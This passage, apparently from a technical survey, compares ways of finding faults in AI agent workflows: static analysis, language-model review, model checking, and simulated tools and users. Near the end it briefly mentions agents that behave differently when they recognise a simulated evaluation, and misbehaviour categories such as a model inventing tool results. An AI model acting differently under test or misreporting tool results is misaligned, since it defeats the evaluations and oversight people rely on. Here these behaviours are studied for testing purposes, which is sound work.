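No published trial appears to have given the same agent designs to a reviewer and a model checker and compared what they found. The paired test in *TraceFix* comes close but had no reviewer. The evidence therefore comes from studies that each cover part of the comparison, and which method works better depends on the fault. Static analysis clearly outperforms review by language models on faults that are visible in a workflow's graph. Executing a control model helps most with faults that occur only after an unusual order of events or a partial failure, though the best evidence for this comes from cloud software. Only a reader who knows what the agent is for can find a wrong requirement.

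### A benchmark of 135 workflow bugs

Chen and colleagues, who published their analyser, APSIS, in November 2026, made the largest comparison of static analysis with language-model review. They collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks and excluded those about configuration, the environment or the quality of the language model, which left 783 workflow bugs. About a quarter of these can be found from the connections between steps alone. Finding the rest requires knowing how a step behaves, such as whether it can run without one of its inputs.

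For the benchmark, they chose 135 bugs that they could reproduce in a small workflow and that had a fix accepted by the project's maintainers. Each buggy workflow is paired with its fixed version, so a perfect checker would flag all of the first and none of the second. The bugs fall into six kinds, and APSIS found at least 81% of each:

| Kind of bug | What goes wrong | Buggy versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
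|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled or runaway workflow | A step can never start, or a loop has no exit | 81% | 5% |
| Broken data handoff | A step produces a type of data that the next step cannot accept | 84% | 0% |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a step that does not exist, or a branch leads nowhere | 88% | 20% |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel steps overwrite each other's results | 81% | 6% |
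| Unwired subflow | A workflow nested inside another never receives a required input | 85% | 8% |
| Role or interrupt violation | A coordinating agent holds tools it should not have, or an approval comes at the wrong point | 89% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues ran three other kinds of checker on the same workflows: the frameworks' own validators, which check a workflow when it is compiled; CodeQL, a general static analyser for source code, which they also extended to read workflow graphs; and three language models, which reviewed the workflows from the source code alone.

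| Checker | Buggy versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Framework validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The validators scored zero partly because the bugs came from issue trackers, and a bug that a validator catches is unlikely to reach one. CodeQL did badly because developers build workflows through ordinary function calls, which CodeQL does not treat as a graph.

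The language models found about as many bugs as APSIS, but they also flagged between half and two-thirds of the fixed versions. Chen and colleagues combine precision (P, the share of flagged workflows that are buggy) and recall (R, the share of buggy workflows that are flagged) into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). The three models scored 0.68 or 0.69, and APSIS scored 0.87. The models barely did better than a program that flagged every workflow, which would score 0.67 on this benchmark, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. When Chen and colleagues also required the models to name the right kind of bug, recall fell to between 39% and 44%.

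False alarms matter even more outside the benchmark, where most workflows presumably work. If 100 out of 1,000 workflows had a bug, GPT-5.5 would flag 80 of those and 486 of the other 900 at the benchmark's rates, so about one flag in seven would be right. APSIS would flag 84 of the buggy workflows and 72 of the others, so just over half of its flags would be right.

The test put the language models at a disadvantage in some ways. The prompt asked for a separate verdict on each kind of bug, which gave them six chances to wrongly flag a correct workflow. They also could not see comments that might have explained an odd-looking design, and some fixed versions may contain other bugs that a reviewer would be right to flag. APSIS had an advantage because its detectors and the benchmark drew on the same pool of reports.

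Even so, the high rate of false alarms is probably not just an effect of the prompt, because it also appears in hardware design review. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) gave language models pairs of hardware modules, one correct and one buggy, and their shared specification. The language models, which could not run anything, rarely missed a bug but often rejected the correct module. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models rejected too much correct Python code.

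### Bugs that leave the graph unchanged

This benchmark cannot show what execution would add. Chen and colleagues included a bug only if it left a "static graph signature", a difference between the graphs of the buggy and fixed workflows. Static analysis could therefore, in principle, find every bug in the benchmark, and they did not run a control model on any of them.

The double refund from earlier sections would probably not have qualified. Its repair changes the idempotency key but leaves the steps and their connections unchanged. None of APSIS's twelve detectors checks what happens when a service acts on a request but its reply is lost.

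Static analysis can still find faults that show up only in unusual runs. Chen and colleagues ran APSIS on more than 40 maintained open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One was in an example workflow in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, where parallel steps summarise parts of a batch and write to one shared list. The developer had not specified how to merge the results, so a test with a small batch would pass, but if two steps finish in the same round, one summary overwrites the other or the run aborts.

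Another bug was in LangChain's standard function for creating agents. Its router could return the name of a step missing from its list of destinations, which crashed the run. This could happen only if every pending tool call in that turn had already been answered, for example from a cache. In a third project, a shared variable let a person's approval resume the wrong run, a fault similar to the one in the refund agent's approval flag. The 36 bugs include only confirmed reports, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate of false alarms on real projects.

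### Searching every path through a workflow

*Agentproof* had already checked workflow logic before execution in March 2026, for four frameworks, although Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no tool did so before APSIS. APSIS covers more kinds of bug because it also records how each step behaves. With only its rules about connections, it found 50% of the bugs in the benchmark, and the behavioural rules found 46 more bugs.

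*Agentproof* comes close to executing a control model when it checks policies about the order of steps. It converts each policy into a small automaton. For example, the automaton for a policy that a human review must follow a drafted email has three states: idle, waiting for a review, and violated. The tool then searches the workflow graph and the automaton together, visiting every reachable pair of workflow step and automaton state.

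The paper compares this search with ten random runs through each of 18 workflows. The search found every violation of this type that the random runs found, plus one they missed, in which no review followed a drafted email. It never needed more than 24 pairs. This is only one example of an exhaustive search finding a fault that sampled runs missed, and the authors wrote the workflows themselves and seeded them with known kinds of fault. The search also ignores branch conditions, so it may report paths that the code would never take, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

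*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether workflows that pass such checks do better when they run. Its checker is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A language model writes down what each step needs and should produce, and the checker confirms that earlier steps provide everything a later one needs. In one faulty workflow, a step had to verify a software fix using evidence from an earlier step but never received that evidence.

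Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 workflows for answering questions about AI papers, and 21 failed the check. Thirteen of those broke only rules about the workflow as a whole, so checking each step's conditions separately would have passed them. Wang and colleagues then took three passing and three failing workflows for each of two benchmarks and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard software tasks, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

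Each group had only three workflows, so the choice of workflows could account for some of this difference. Workflows that pass may also be better in ways the checker does not test. The check assumes that the language model does each step correctly when it has the right inputs, so passing makes success more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Language models reviewing code

Reviewers that can explore a whole repository have more information than APSIS's language models had. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested such reviewers on 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments for 71.9% of the changes, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. If reviewers keep improving at that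 rate, any estimate of what language models miss will soon be out of date.

These reviewers could run the code but seldom did. They used 75% of their turns for reading and searching and 8% for running code. Running it sometimes helped, as when Opus 5 ran a video downloader on archived web pages and found that it extracted identifiers from only two of the nine pages tested.

Six frontier models reviewing code changes opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the changed lines were enough to reveal it. The reviewers did worse on 800 changes from two large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible from the changed lines alone. In a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, every language model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change description both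 described what the code was supposed to do. Running the condition would have avoided this problem because comments don't affect the result.

Language models also catch bugs that people miss. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change was merged. The human reviewers were better at spotting problems that would make code harder to maintain. Yang and colleagues count only whether the reviewer found a known bug, so their results don't measure false alarms.

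Code review is also a different task from design review. A code reviewer has an implementation to read and a description of its purpose, while a design reviewer has to judge the purpose itself and may have no code. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a language model could find inconsistent terms and identifiers between pairs of design documents for a bank account system. This is one of eleven aspects of review that the paper lists. It can miss a design that makes the same payment twice, because the documents describing that design can still use consistent terms.

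### Faults that passed design review at Amazon

The best-known evidence about people reviewing designs comes from Amazon. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes the use of TLA+ on ten large systems, including DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data to several data centres. The engineer responsible for DynamoDB's replication had written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions, and had tested the code with lost, repeated and reordered messages. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model. The model checker, TLC, found a bug that could lose data after a sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. The bug had survived extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing.

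In another case, closer to an experiment, an engineer modelled an algorithm with a known bug that several design and code reviews had missed and that had taken months of testing to appear. The model checker TLC found the bug in seconds. The engineer then added a fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, and TLC found that the problem could still occur in a different way. A stronger fix then passed the check.

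Competent reviewers can miss such bugs because the steps can run in so many orders. Two processes with five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and three can interleave in 756,756. A reviewer can follow only a few of these and has to choose them by intuition. Newcombe and colleagues consider intuition a poor guide to how often "extremely rare" combinations occur in a system that handles millions of requests per second.

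Their account is an experience report by engineers who favour the method. They used it where they expected subtle bugs and do not count the faults that reviews had already caught. The report is good evidence that model checking finds some serious faults that careful review misses, but it does not estimate how many.

Ten years later, Amazon had added other methods. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai (2025) report that many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so since 2019 Amazon has developed P, a language for describing systems as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 storage team used P to remove several design bugs before a major change to how the service keeps its data consistent. Amazon also simulates systems with controlled timing, and it ran 733 fault-injection experiments for its retail site before the 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai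 cite a 2014 study in which 92% of catastrophic failures in distributed systems began with code that mishandled a non-fatal error.

A slowdown made worse by retries is hard to find with either a design review or an ordinary search. A service slows down, its clients time out and retry, and the retries slow it further. Each client follows its rules and the system is not deadlocked, but customers cannot use it. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model this in 2015. Amazon now uses discrete-event simulation, which runs a model with realistic delays and traffic volumes. A company with thousands of agents calling one tool could have the same problem, and a search of a single agent's control model would not reveal it.

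The Amazon evidence applies to some agents much more than others. The first version of the refund agent had only seven possible runs, and a careful reader can check them all. Teams of agents that share files, locks or approvals are more like Amazon's systems, because the number of possible orders of events grows in the same way. Amazon's reviewers were people, and a language model can read a design many more times than they could. However, model review does not yet match execution on databases and similar software, where Specula found far more bugs than Claude Code did by itself.

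### Experiments on reading and testing

In controlled experiments on ordinary programs, by contrast, code reading often outperforms testing. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults by reading the code, testing it against its specification, or choosing tests to execute every statement. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a report from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, describes an experiment with the same three techniques. Code reading detected the most errors with the least effort, and tests chosen to cover the code's structure detected the fewest. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing*, a summary that draws on Basili and Selby and a later paper on inspections, reports that code reading finds about 80% more faults per hour than testing.

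A later experiment is more relevant here because the faults originated in the design. Andersson, Thelin and colleagues (2003) had 51 master's students inspect the design documents for one version of a program and test the running code of another. The two versions contained 13 and 14 faults. Inspection found significantly more faults and took significantly less time to find them. The students also had more to learn before they could do the testing.

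Attempts to pool such experiments have not produced a consistent result, partly because the studies are small and the replications differ. The experiments also measured a weaker kind of execution than model checking, since the testers chose a limited set of inputs, while a model checker visits every state within its bounds. A few scripted tests in which every tool works may well find fewer design faults than an hour of reading.

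Reading also saves the work of tracing a failure to its cause. Runeson and Andrews (2003), in *Detection or isolation of defects?*, distinguish detecting a failure from isolating its cause. A failed test does only the first, whereas a reader who spots a faulty line has already found the cause. A counterexample falls in between, because it lists every step leading to the violation but the developer must still decide which of them should change.

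Safety engineers generally use both execution and design review. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, lists simulation of a design's dynamic behaviour alongside inspection, walk-throughs and formal verification as ways to verify a software architecture. The list reflects a standards committee's judgement, so it does not show which method finds more faults.

### Which method can find which fault

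The table below applies this evidence to six possible faults in an agent's control logic. Most entries are judgements based on how each method works, because only APSIS has measured detection rates on agent workflows, and only for faults like the first three.

| Fault | Design review | Static analysis | Searching a control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable step | Yes, if the reader traces the connections, which is harder in a large graph | Yes, by listing every step that the start can reach | Yes, but only if the author checks that each step can occur |
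| Endless loop | Usually, if the loop has no exit; less reliably if a counter resets | Yes, if a rule requires an exit or a limit | Yes, if the author checks that every run ends |
| Lost update | Only if the reader knows how the framework merges parallel writes | Yes, by flagging parallel writes that have no merge rule | Yes, if the model treats reading and writing as separate steps |
| Rare ordering | Seldom, because there are too many orders to follow | Only if the ordering comes from a known pattern | Yes, for every order within the search's bounds |
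| Retry after partial success | Yes, if the reader asks what happens when a reply is lost | Only with a rule that covers the tool and its retries | Yes, if the model includes lost replies and delayed requests |
| Wrong requirement | Yes, if the reader knows what the agent is for | No, because the code matches the requirement | No, because the search checks the requirement as written |

Fault injection in the real code can also expose a bad retry, as in Li's experiments, but only for the faults and timings that the tester chooses.

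An invariant can hold only because the step that could violate it is unreachable, as in the misspelt refund model, so a quick look at the graph may reveal more than a search. Whether a search finds the lost update depends on the model's level of detail. Suppose two agents each read a list, add an item and write the list back. If the control model treats this as one step, the second agent always starts from the first agent's result, so the search finds no fault. Modelling the read and the write as separate steps lets the search find the order in which both agents read before either writes, which loses one of the items.

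Static analysis can come first because it is fast enough to run after every change. A control model takes more work and is easiest to justify for the parts of an agent that combine retries, approvals or shared state. If a language model reviews the design, the developer could ask it for the exact steps that lead to each suspected fault, try those steps in a control model or a test, and discard any fault that they don't reproduce. Specula checks its own suspected bugs in much the same way.

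### Wrong and missing requirements

*Agentproof* includes a policy, labelled "Deploy approval", that requires an approval after a deployment. A workflow that releases new software and then asks for permission satisfies this policy. If the company wants approval before release, which is the usual reason for having an approval step, even a thorough search will check the wrong order. A person who knows how releases work could see the mistake by reading the policy's one line.

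The email policy has a less obvious gap. The paper's automaton reports a violation only if the agent drafts a second email while the first is still waiting for review, so an agent that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops would pass. A developer could find this by testing the policy on such a run, but someone would first have to decide that the run should fail.

A missing requirement is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is nothing on the page to question. For example, neither invariant in the refund model restricts where the money goes. If a customer can ask for a refund to a different card, the agent could pay a thief exactly once, with a person's approval, and satisfy both invariants. A search of the model would not report this, because the model has no variable for the card. A reviewer who has worked on payment fraud would probably ask about it.

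Writing the control model can raise such questions before anyone runs it. Writing one of Amazon's TLA+ models uncovered several important ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation, although the model revealed no bugs. However, an author who does not know about refund fraud could write a precise, seemingly complete model without thinking of the card.

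## How closely simulated tools and users match real ones

Recordings can't supply responses to new calls, so a test that lets the agent make new calls needs simulated tools. If the agent also talks to customers, the test needs a simulated customer. If a simulated tool accepts bad requests or refuses good ones, the test can pass a faulty agent or fail a sound one.

### Four kinds of simulated tool

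Suppose the refund agent sends a refund for order A, gets no reply, and looks up order A to decide whether to send the refund again. The refund is a write, because it changes a record at the payment service, and the lookup is a read. A simulated payment service is useful for testing this decision only if the lookup reflects any change the refund made.

A fixed stub returns the same answer every time. If the stub for the refund status lookup always returns "not refunded", the agent resends a refund that has already gone through. If the developer changes the answer to "refunded", the agent stops even when the first request was lost. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, a guide to a testing tool for agents, makes the same objection using the example of flight bookings, whose status depends on earlier calls.

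A hand-coded service avoids this by keeping a small database, so the refund changes a record and the lookup finds the change. Li's sandbox works this way. So does tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with one database for an airline and one for a shop. The simulated state is wrong where the programmer has misunderstood the real service. For example, the simulation may show a refund at once when the real service takes a minute. Hand-coding is also slow, so few such services exist. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts only five domains in tau2-bench and eight in ACEBench, another collection.

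Developers can instead generate the code from observed behaviour. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for apps such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace app Lark. People first made valid calls to the real apps from test accounts. A language model then altered these calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, and the researchers recorded how the real servers responded. For each tool, a language model wrote a Python program that reproduces the recorded behaviour and saves any changes. A simulated payment service built this way would save the refund for the later lookup, but it could lack a rule that no recorded call had triggered, such as refusing refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

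The last option is to have a language model invent each reply from a description of the tool. This approach goes back to ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024). Castellani and colleagues have since generated 73,883 simulated tools, and Alibaba's Qwen team, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), trained language models specifically to predict what tools return. OpenAI uses a tool simulator when it replays recorded traffic with a new model. Much of the recent work is meant for training agents, where variety matters most. Castellani and colleagues consider hand-built environments better suited to evaluation, which needs reproducible results.

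A language model simulating a refund tool and a lookup tool has no database, so it can answer a lookup correctly after a refund only if it receives some record of the refund. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short written summary of the state, which a language model updates after every call. If the summary is "apples in cart: 3" and the agent removes one, the new summary should be "apples in cart: 2". An update can be wrong or omit a detail that a later read needs. In the Strands simulator, the developer has to mark which tools share a state. If the developer forgets to link the refund tool to the lookup tool, the lookup won't reflect the refund.

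### Right reply, wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models keep track of state, using 400 tool calls from 167 small coded environments. For each call, a language model received the state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. Its predictions had to match the results of running the code exactly, so the scores don't depend on anyone's judgement.

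GLM-5 had the most correct replies of the seven language models in the main test. Its results show how far the two scores can diverge:

| Changes caused by the call | GLM-5: reply correct | GLM-5: state correct | State correct, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% | 36–72% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% | 8–28% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% | 24–36% |
| 4 | 86% | 22% | 6–30% |
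| 5 | 90% | 2% | 0–4% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 70% | 28% | 4–28% |

The scores rise again in the last row because some of the largest updates repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Over all 400 calls, the seven models got the state right 32.5% to 42.3% of the time. A simulator that never changed anything would score 25%, because 100 of the calls do not change the state.

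Exact matching is too strict for calls that store the time they ran, because no language model can predict that time from the code. But such values were present in only about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so most of those failures had another cause. A common one was that the model left out a new record, such as a log entry, that the call should have created.

For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong states on these calls came with a fully correct reply. An agent tested with such a simulator would see no sign of a problem in the reply. It might receive confirmation of a refund, then look up the order later and find no refund.

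The models had the tool's source code and the exact starting state, which a simulator working from documentation would lack. But many tests don't need the whole state to be right, and newer language models may do better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised scores on state-changing calls only a little, from 10–23% to 19–25%.

### Hidden faults and false faults

A simulator hides a fault if it lets an agent pass a test it would fail with the real tool, and creates a false fault if it fails an agent that would have succeeded with the real tool.

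Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error when they compared simulated versions of 14 Lark tools with 50 recorded interactions with the real ones, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before each comparison, they restored the state in which the real call had started, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a mismatch.

| | Simulators written from documentation | Simulators written from observed behaviour |
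|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as the real tool | 29 of 50 (58%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Accepted a call that the real tool refused | 8 | 1 |
| Refused a call that the real tool accepted | 13 | 2 |

A simulator that accepted every call would have matched 25 of the 50, so documentation alone added little. Observed behaviour helped a great deal, though the test covered only one app and a small sample. The 94% would also be weaker evidence if the code was written from any of the same 50 interactions.

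A simulator could hide one of the agent failures that Wang and colleagues describe. To make a coworker the host of a meeting, an agent has to convert the coworker's phone number into Lark's internal user ID. Weaker language models skipped this step and used the phone number as the ID, which causes an error. If a simulated calendar accepted the phone number, the agent would pass the test and then fail with the real app.

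*EnvSimBench* gives an example of a false fault. One call adds three wildlife sightings to a database. The real code accepts them, but three language models simulating it rejected them for "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, which are valid. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within one minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. An agent that had made the correct call would then retry or give up, and the test would record this as the agent's failure.

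*Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator whose design could create false faults. When the agent's call matches a recorded one, the simulator returns the real service's recorded reply. If the call differs slightly, a language model adapts the recorded reply. As a result, 78.9% of replies are exact copies of real ones. But the simulator returns a tool error for any call unlike the recorded ones, even if the real service would have accepted it.

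In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Gecko, the simulator mostly erred by accepting incorrect calls. Its fixed rules caught every malformed call, such as one with a missing argument. A language model then checked for arguments that had the right type but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool requires its stock ticker. This check caught 63% to 71% of such errors, depending on the language model, and so missed about a third. The check did not reject any correct calls.

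In a second, less direct test, Zhang and colleagues had no correct replies to compare with, so they asked a language model to judge whether GPT-4o had completed a set of tasks. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated, which means simulation led it to mistake more successes for failures. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases, missing one in eight even with real tools.

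A simulator with these error rates can still be useful. Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task before it calls the real tools, which raised GPT-4o's score on a tool-calling benchmark from 76.9% to 84.6%. A simulator's mistake does limited harm in rehearsal because the agent then works with real replies. In a test before release, the mistake goes uncorrected unless the developer also runs some of the calls on a real test account. Repeating a failed call there will show whether the simulator caused the failure. Faults that the simulator hides are harder to find because the simulated run looks normal, so the developer also has to repeat some of the calls that succeeded.

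### When code branches on the exact error

A person or a language model can often make sense of an error message whatever its wording. Control code usually can't, because it compares a code or a field with fixed values. The refund agent's error handling might look like this:

```
if code == 401:        # login expired
    renew_login()
    retry()
elif code == 400:      # bad argument
    return_error_to_language_model()
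else:
    hand_over_to_person()
```

Suppose a request has both an expired login and an invalid amount. A service that checks the login first returns 401, and one that checks the amount first returns 400. Both replies are plausible, but they lead to different branches in the agent's control logic. If the real service returns 401 and the simulated one returns 400, the test won't run `renew_login` at that point and could miss a bug in it.

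Castellani and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch was the main problem in their simulator. They compared its replies with those of 20 hand-coded tools, and 151 of 161 matched. Most of the other ten differed because the real code ran its checks in a different order, for example authenticating before or after validating the arguments. A 94% match rate is good for most purposes, but control logic is most sensitive to the kind of error that remains.

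In *MCP-Persona*, simulators written from documentation returned generic errors instead of the real server's specific codes. The code above would not recognise these errors and would send every failed request to a person, so neither recovery branch would run.

A simulated reply can also have the wrong structure. When a tool in *EnvSimBench* returned a record with a `success` field set to false and an error message, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulating the tool, often returned only the message. It matched the exact reply in 15% of failed calls, although it predicted the state correctly in all of them. A language model would understand the message alone, but control code that reads the `success` field could crash. Developers can prevent this mismatch by checking each simulated reply against a schema, as the Strands simulator does.

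*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a more flexible standard. File contents and the results of calculations must match exactly, software versions need only be plausible, and timestamps and session tokens need only have a valid format and range. A language model scored each reply against this standard, and the best simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100 and was weakest on factual accuracy. The standard may be too lenient for control code, because in Liu and Lu's replays it mattered whether two logins produced the same token.

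Checking whether a reply looks real is an even weaker test, because a simulated tool can return a convincing 400 error when the real service would have returned 401. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to estimate whether a tool result is real or simulated. This is useful for preventing evaluation awareness, since an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently.

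### Simulated users

A simulated user that follows a fixed script fails when the agent asks a question the script doesn't cover. In tau-bench, a language model plays the customer instead. It receives a goal, such as returning an item, and chats with the agent. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the expected final state.

A simulated user also has a state, which includes what the user has told the agent and agreed to. If the user gives an order number and the agent asks for it again later, the number should be the same. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds two checks to keep this state consistent. One tracks which facts the user has given the agent and makes sure the user gives the rest before the conversation ends. The other prevents the user from leaving while the agent is still waiting for confirmation.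 Without these checks, a simulated user could leave before giving the agent the information it needed, and the test could record a false fault in the agent.

In March 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tau-bench tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose language models, reaching up to 77.8%. The rate was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

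The simulated customers were more polite than real people and gave more information at once. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. When something went wrong, real people complained more, whereas simulated customers tended to suggest another approach. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt that used these findings to ask the simulator to behave more like a person improved some features but made it less realistic overall, and its success rates moved further from those with people.

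The size of the error depends on how it is measured. Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap in success rate between simulated and real users across the difficulty levels. The gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. By this measure, the best simulators are nearly as close to people as people are to one another, even though the simulators write very differently from people.

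Two months earlier, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated users can either underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 shopping tasks from tau-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the simulated and real rates at each level differed by an average of 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

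Part of this gap may come from how the tasks were chosen. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may have failed partly by chance, so it would probably do better in new runs even with the same simulated user. The study would need a second set of simulated runs to separate this effect from the difference between simulated users and people.

The results also depended on the choice of simulator and of people. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four language models played the customer. When people played the customer, it was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulated average of 50% would be about right for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second.

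Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and attributed 48.9% of those with simulated users to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of those with people. Most of the other failures with people were caused by the person's own mistakes or misunderstandings. A developer who relied on simulated users might work on the agent's tool calls when a clearer confirmation message would help more customers.

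Even the people in these studies were playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from them. Automatic scoring of success is also imperfect. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures.

### Control paths that cooperative users leave untested

If the simulated customer always gives complete information and agrees to every proposal, some of the agent's code will never run:

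| What a customer may do | Control path that needs testing |
|---|---|
| Leave out the order number | Asking for missing information before calling a tool |
| Send half a message by accident | Rejecting incomplete arguments |
| Decline a proposal, or never clearly say yes | Blocking the action until the customer agrees |
| Request something no tool can do | Refusing, or handing over to a person |
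| Complain or change the subject | The limit on turns |
| Stop replying | The timeout on waiting for the customer |

Shim and colleagues tested four kinds of difficult user behaviour: requests for unavailable services, off-topic chat, impatience and incomplete messages. Off-topic chat did the most harm, with success rates on average 29.1% lower than with cooperative users. Combining two behaviours could be worse than either alone. On one set of booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate was 92.7% with cooperative users and at least 88.2% with any single behaviour, but 76.1% when users both changed the subject and sent incomplete messages. The models tested are now old, so current agents may cope better.

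The failures also involved control logic. When users requested unavailable services, GPT-4.1-nano repeatedly fetched documentation it had already loaded and reached the 30-step limit more often. A rule that blocks repeated identical calls might have prevented this. The agents also apologised much more often when users were impatient, which used up steps.

Agents also transferred difficult customers to a person so often that Shim and colleagues excluded the eight tasks in which a transfer was the right answer. This made the remaining results easier to interpret but removed the tests of whether an agent transfers customers when it should. A developer would want to restore those tasks and count both missed and unnecessary transfers.

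### What a simulated result can support

None of these studies recommends giving up simulation. Zhou and colleagues value it for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many agents. Simulated tools also avoid the usage limits, private data and real side effects of live services. The Qwen team mainly argues for simulation because it gives developers control. They can request a rare condition, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation, and see how the agent responds.

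A simulated run can show that the control code has a fault. If a simulated customer sends an odd message and the agent issues two refunds, the developer only has to confirm that a real customer could send that message and that the real payment service would carry out both requests. It doesn't matter how often customers would send it, because the control code should always prevent a double refund.

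Comparing two versions of an agent is less certain but reasonable, as long as both face the same simulator. If one version is tested with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and the other with Sonnet 4.5, the nine-point difference Seshadri and colleagues measured could easily exceed the difference between the versions. Even a shared simulator can favour one version, for example if it sends fewer incomplete messages than real users do and only the other version handles them well. Both studies had people use a single agent, so neither shows whether simulated users would rank several agents in the same order as people.

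A success rate from simulation is not a reliable estimate of the rate with real customers, because it can be too high or too low, by an amount that varies with the task, the simulator and the customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest first using simulated users to compare agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Strands Agents recommends adding live tests for critical paths. For the refund agent, these should include a lookup straight after a refund and a request with an expired login, because a simulator can easily get both wrong.

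## Forecasting a new language model's behaviour from replayed traffic

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a newer language model, forecast how often it would misbehave, and checked the forecasts against real conversations after its release. Studies of simulated users, by contrast, compare them with volunteers playing a role. The OpenAI study mostly tests the learned component, not control logic, but its worst errors came from the simulated environment around the language model.

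### How the replay works

The method has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old language model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new language model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known kinds.
5. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, have another language model grade the replies, and use the share that it flags as the forecast.
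6. After release, grade real conversations with the same prompts and compare the rates.

Eleven of the list's 20 categories covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine covered other behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

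Each replay produces only one new reply. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

### The direction of change

The main baseline for the replay was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used before releases. It consists of real prompts that had made earlier language models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories, so three changes of language model gave 27 cases to compare.

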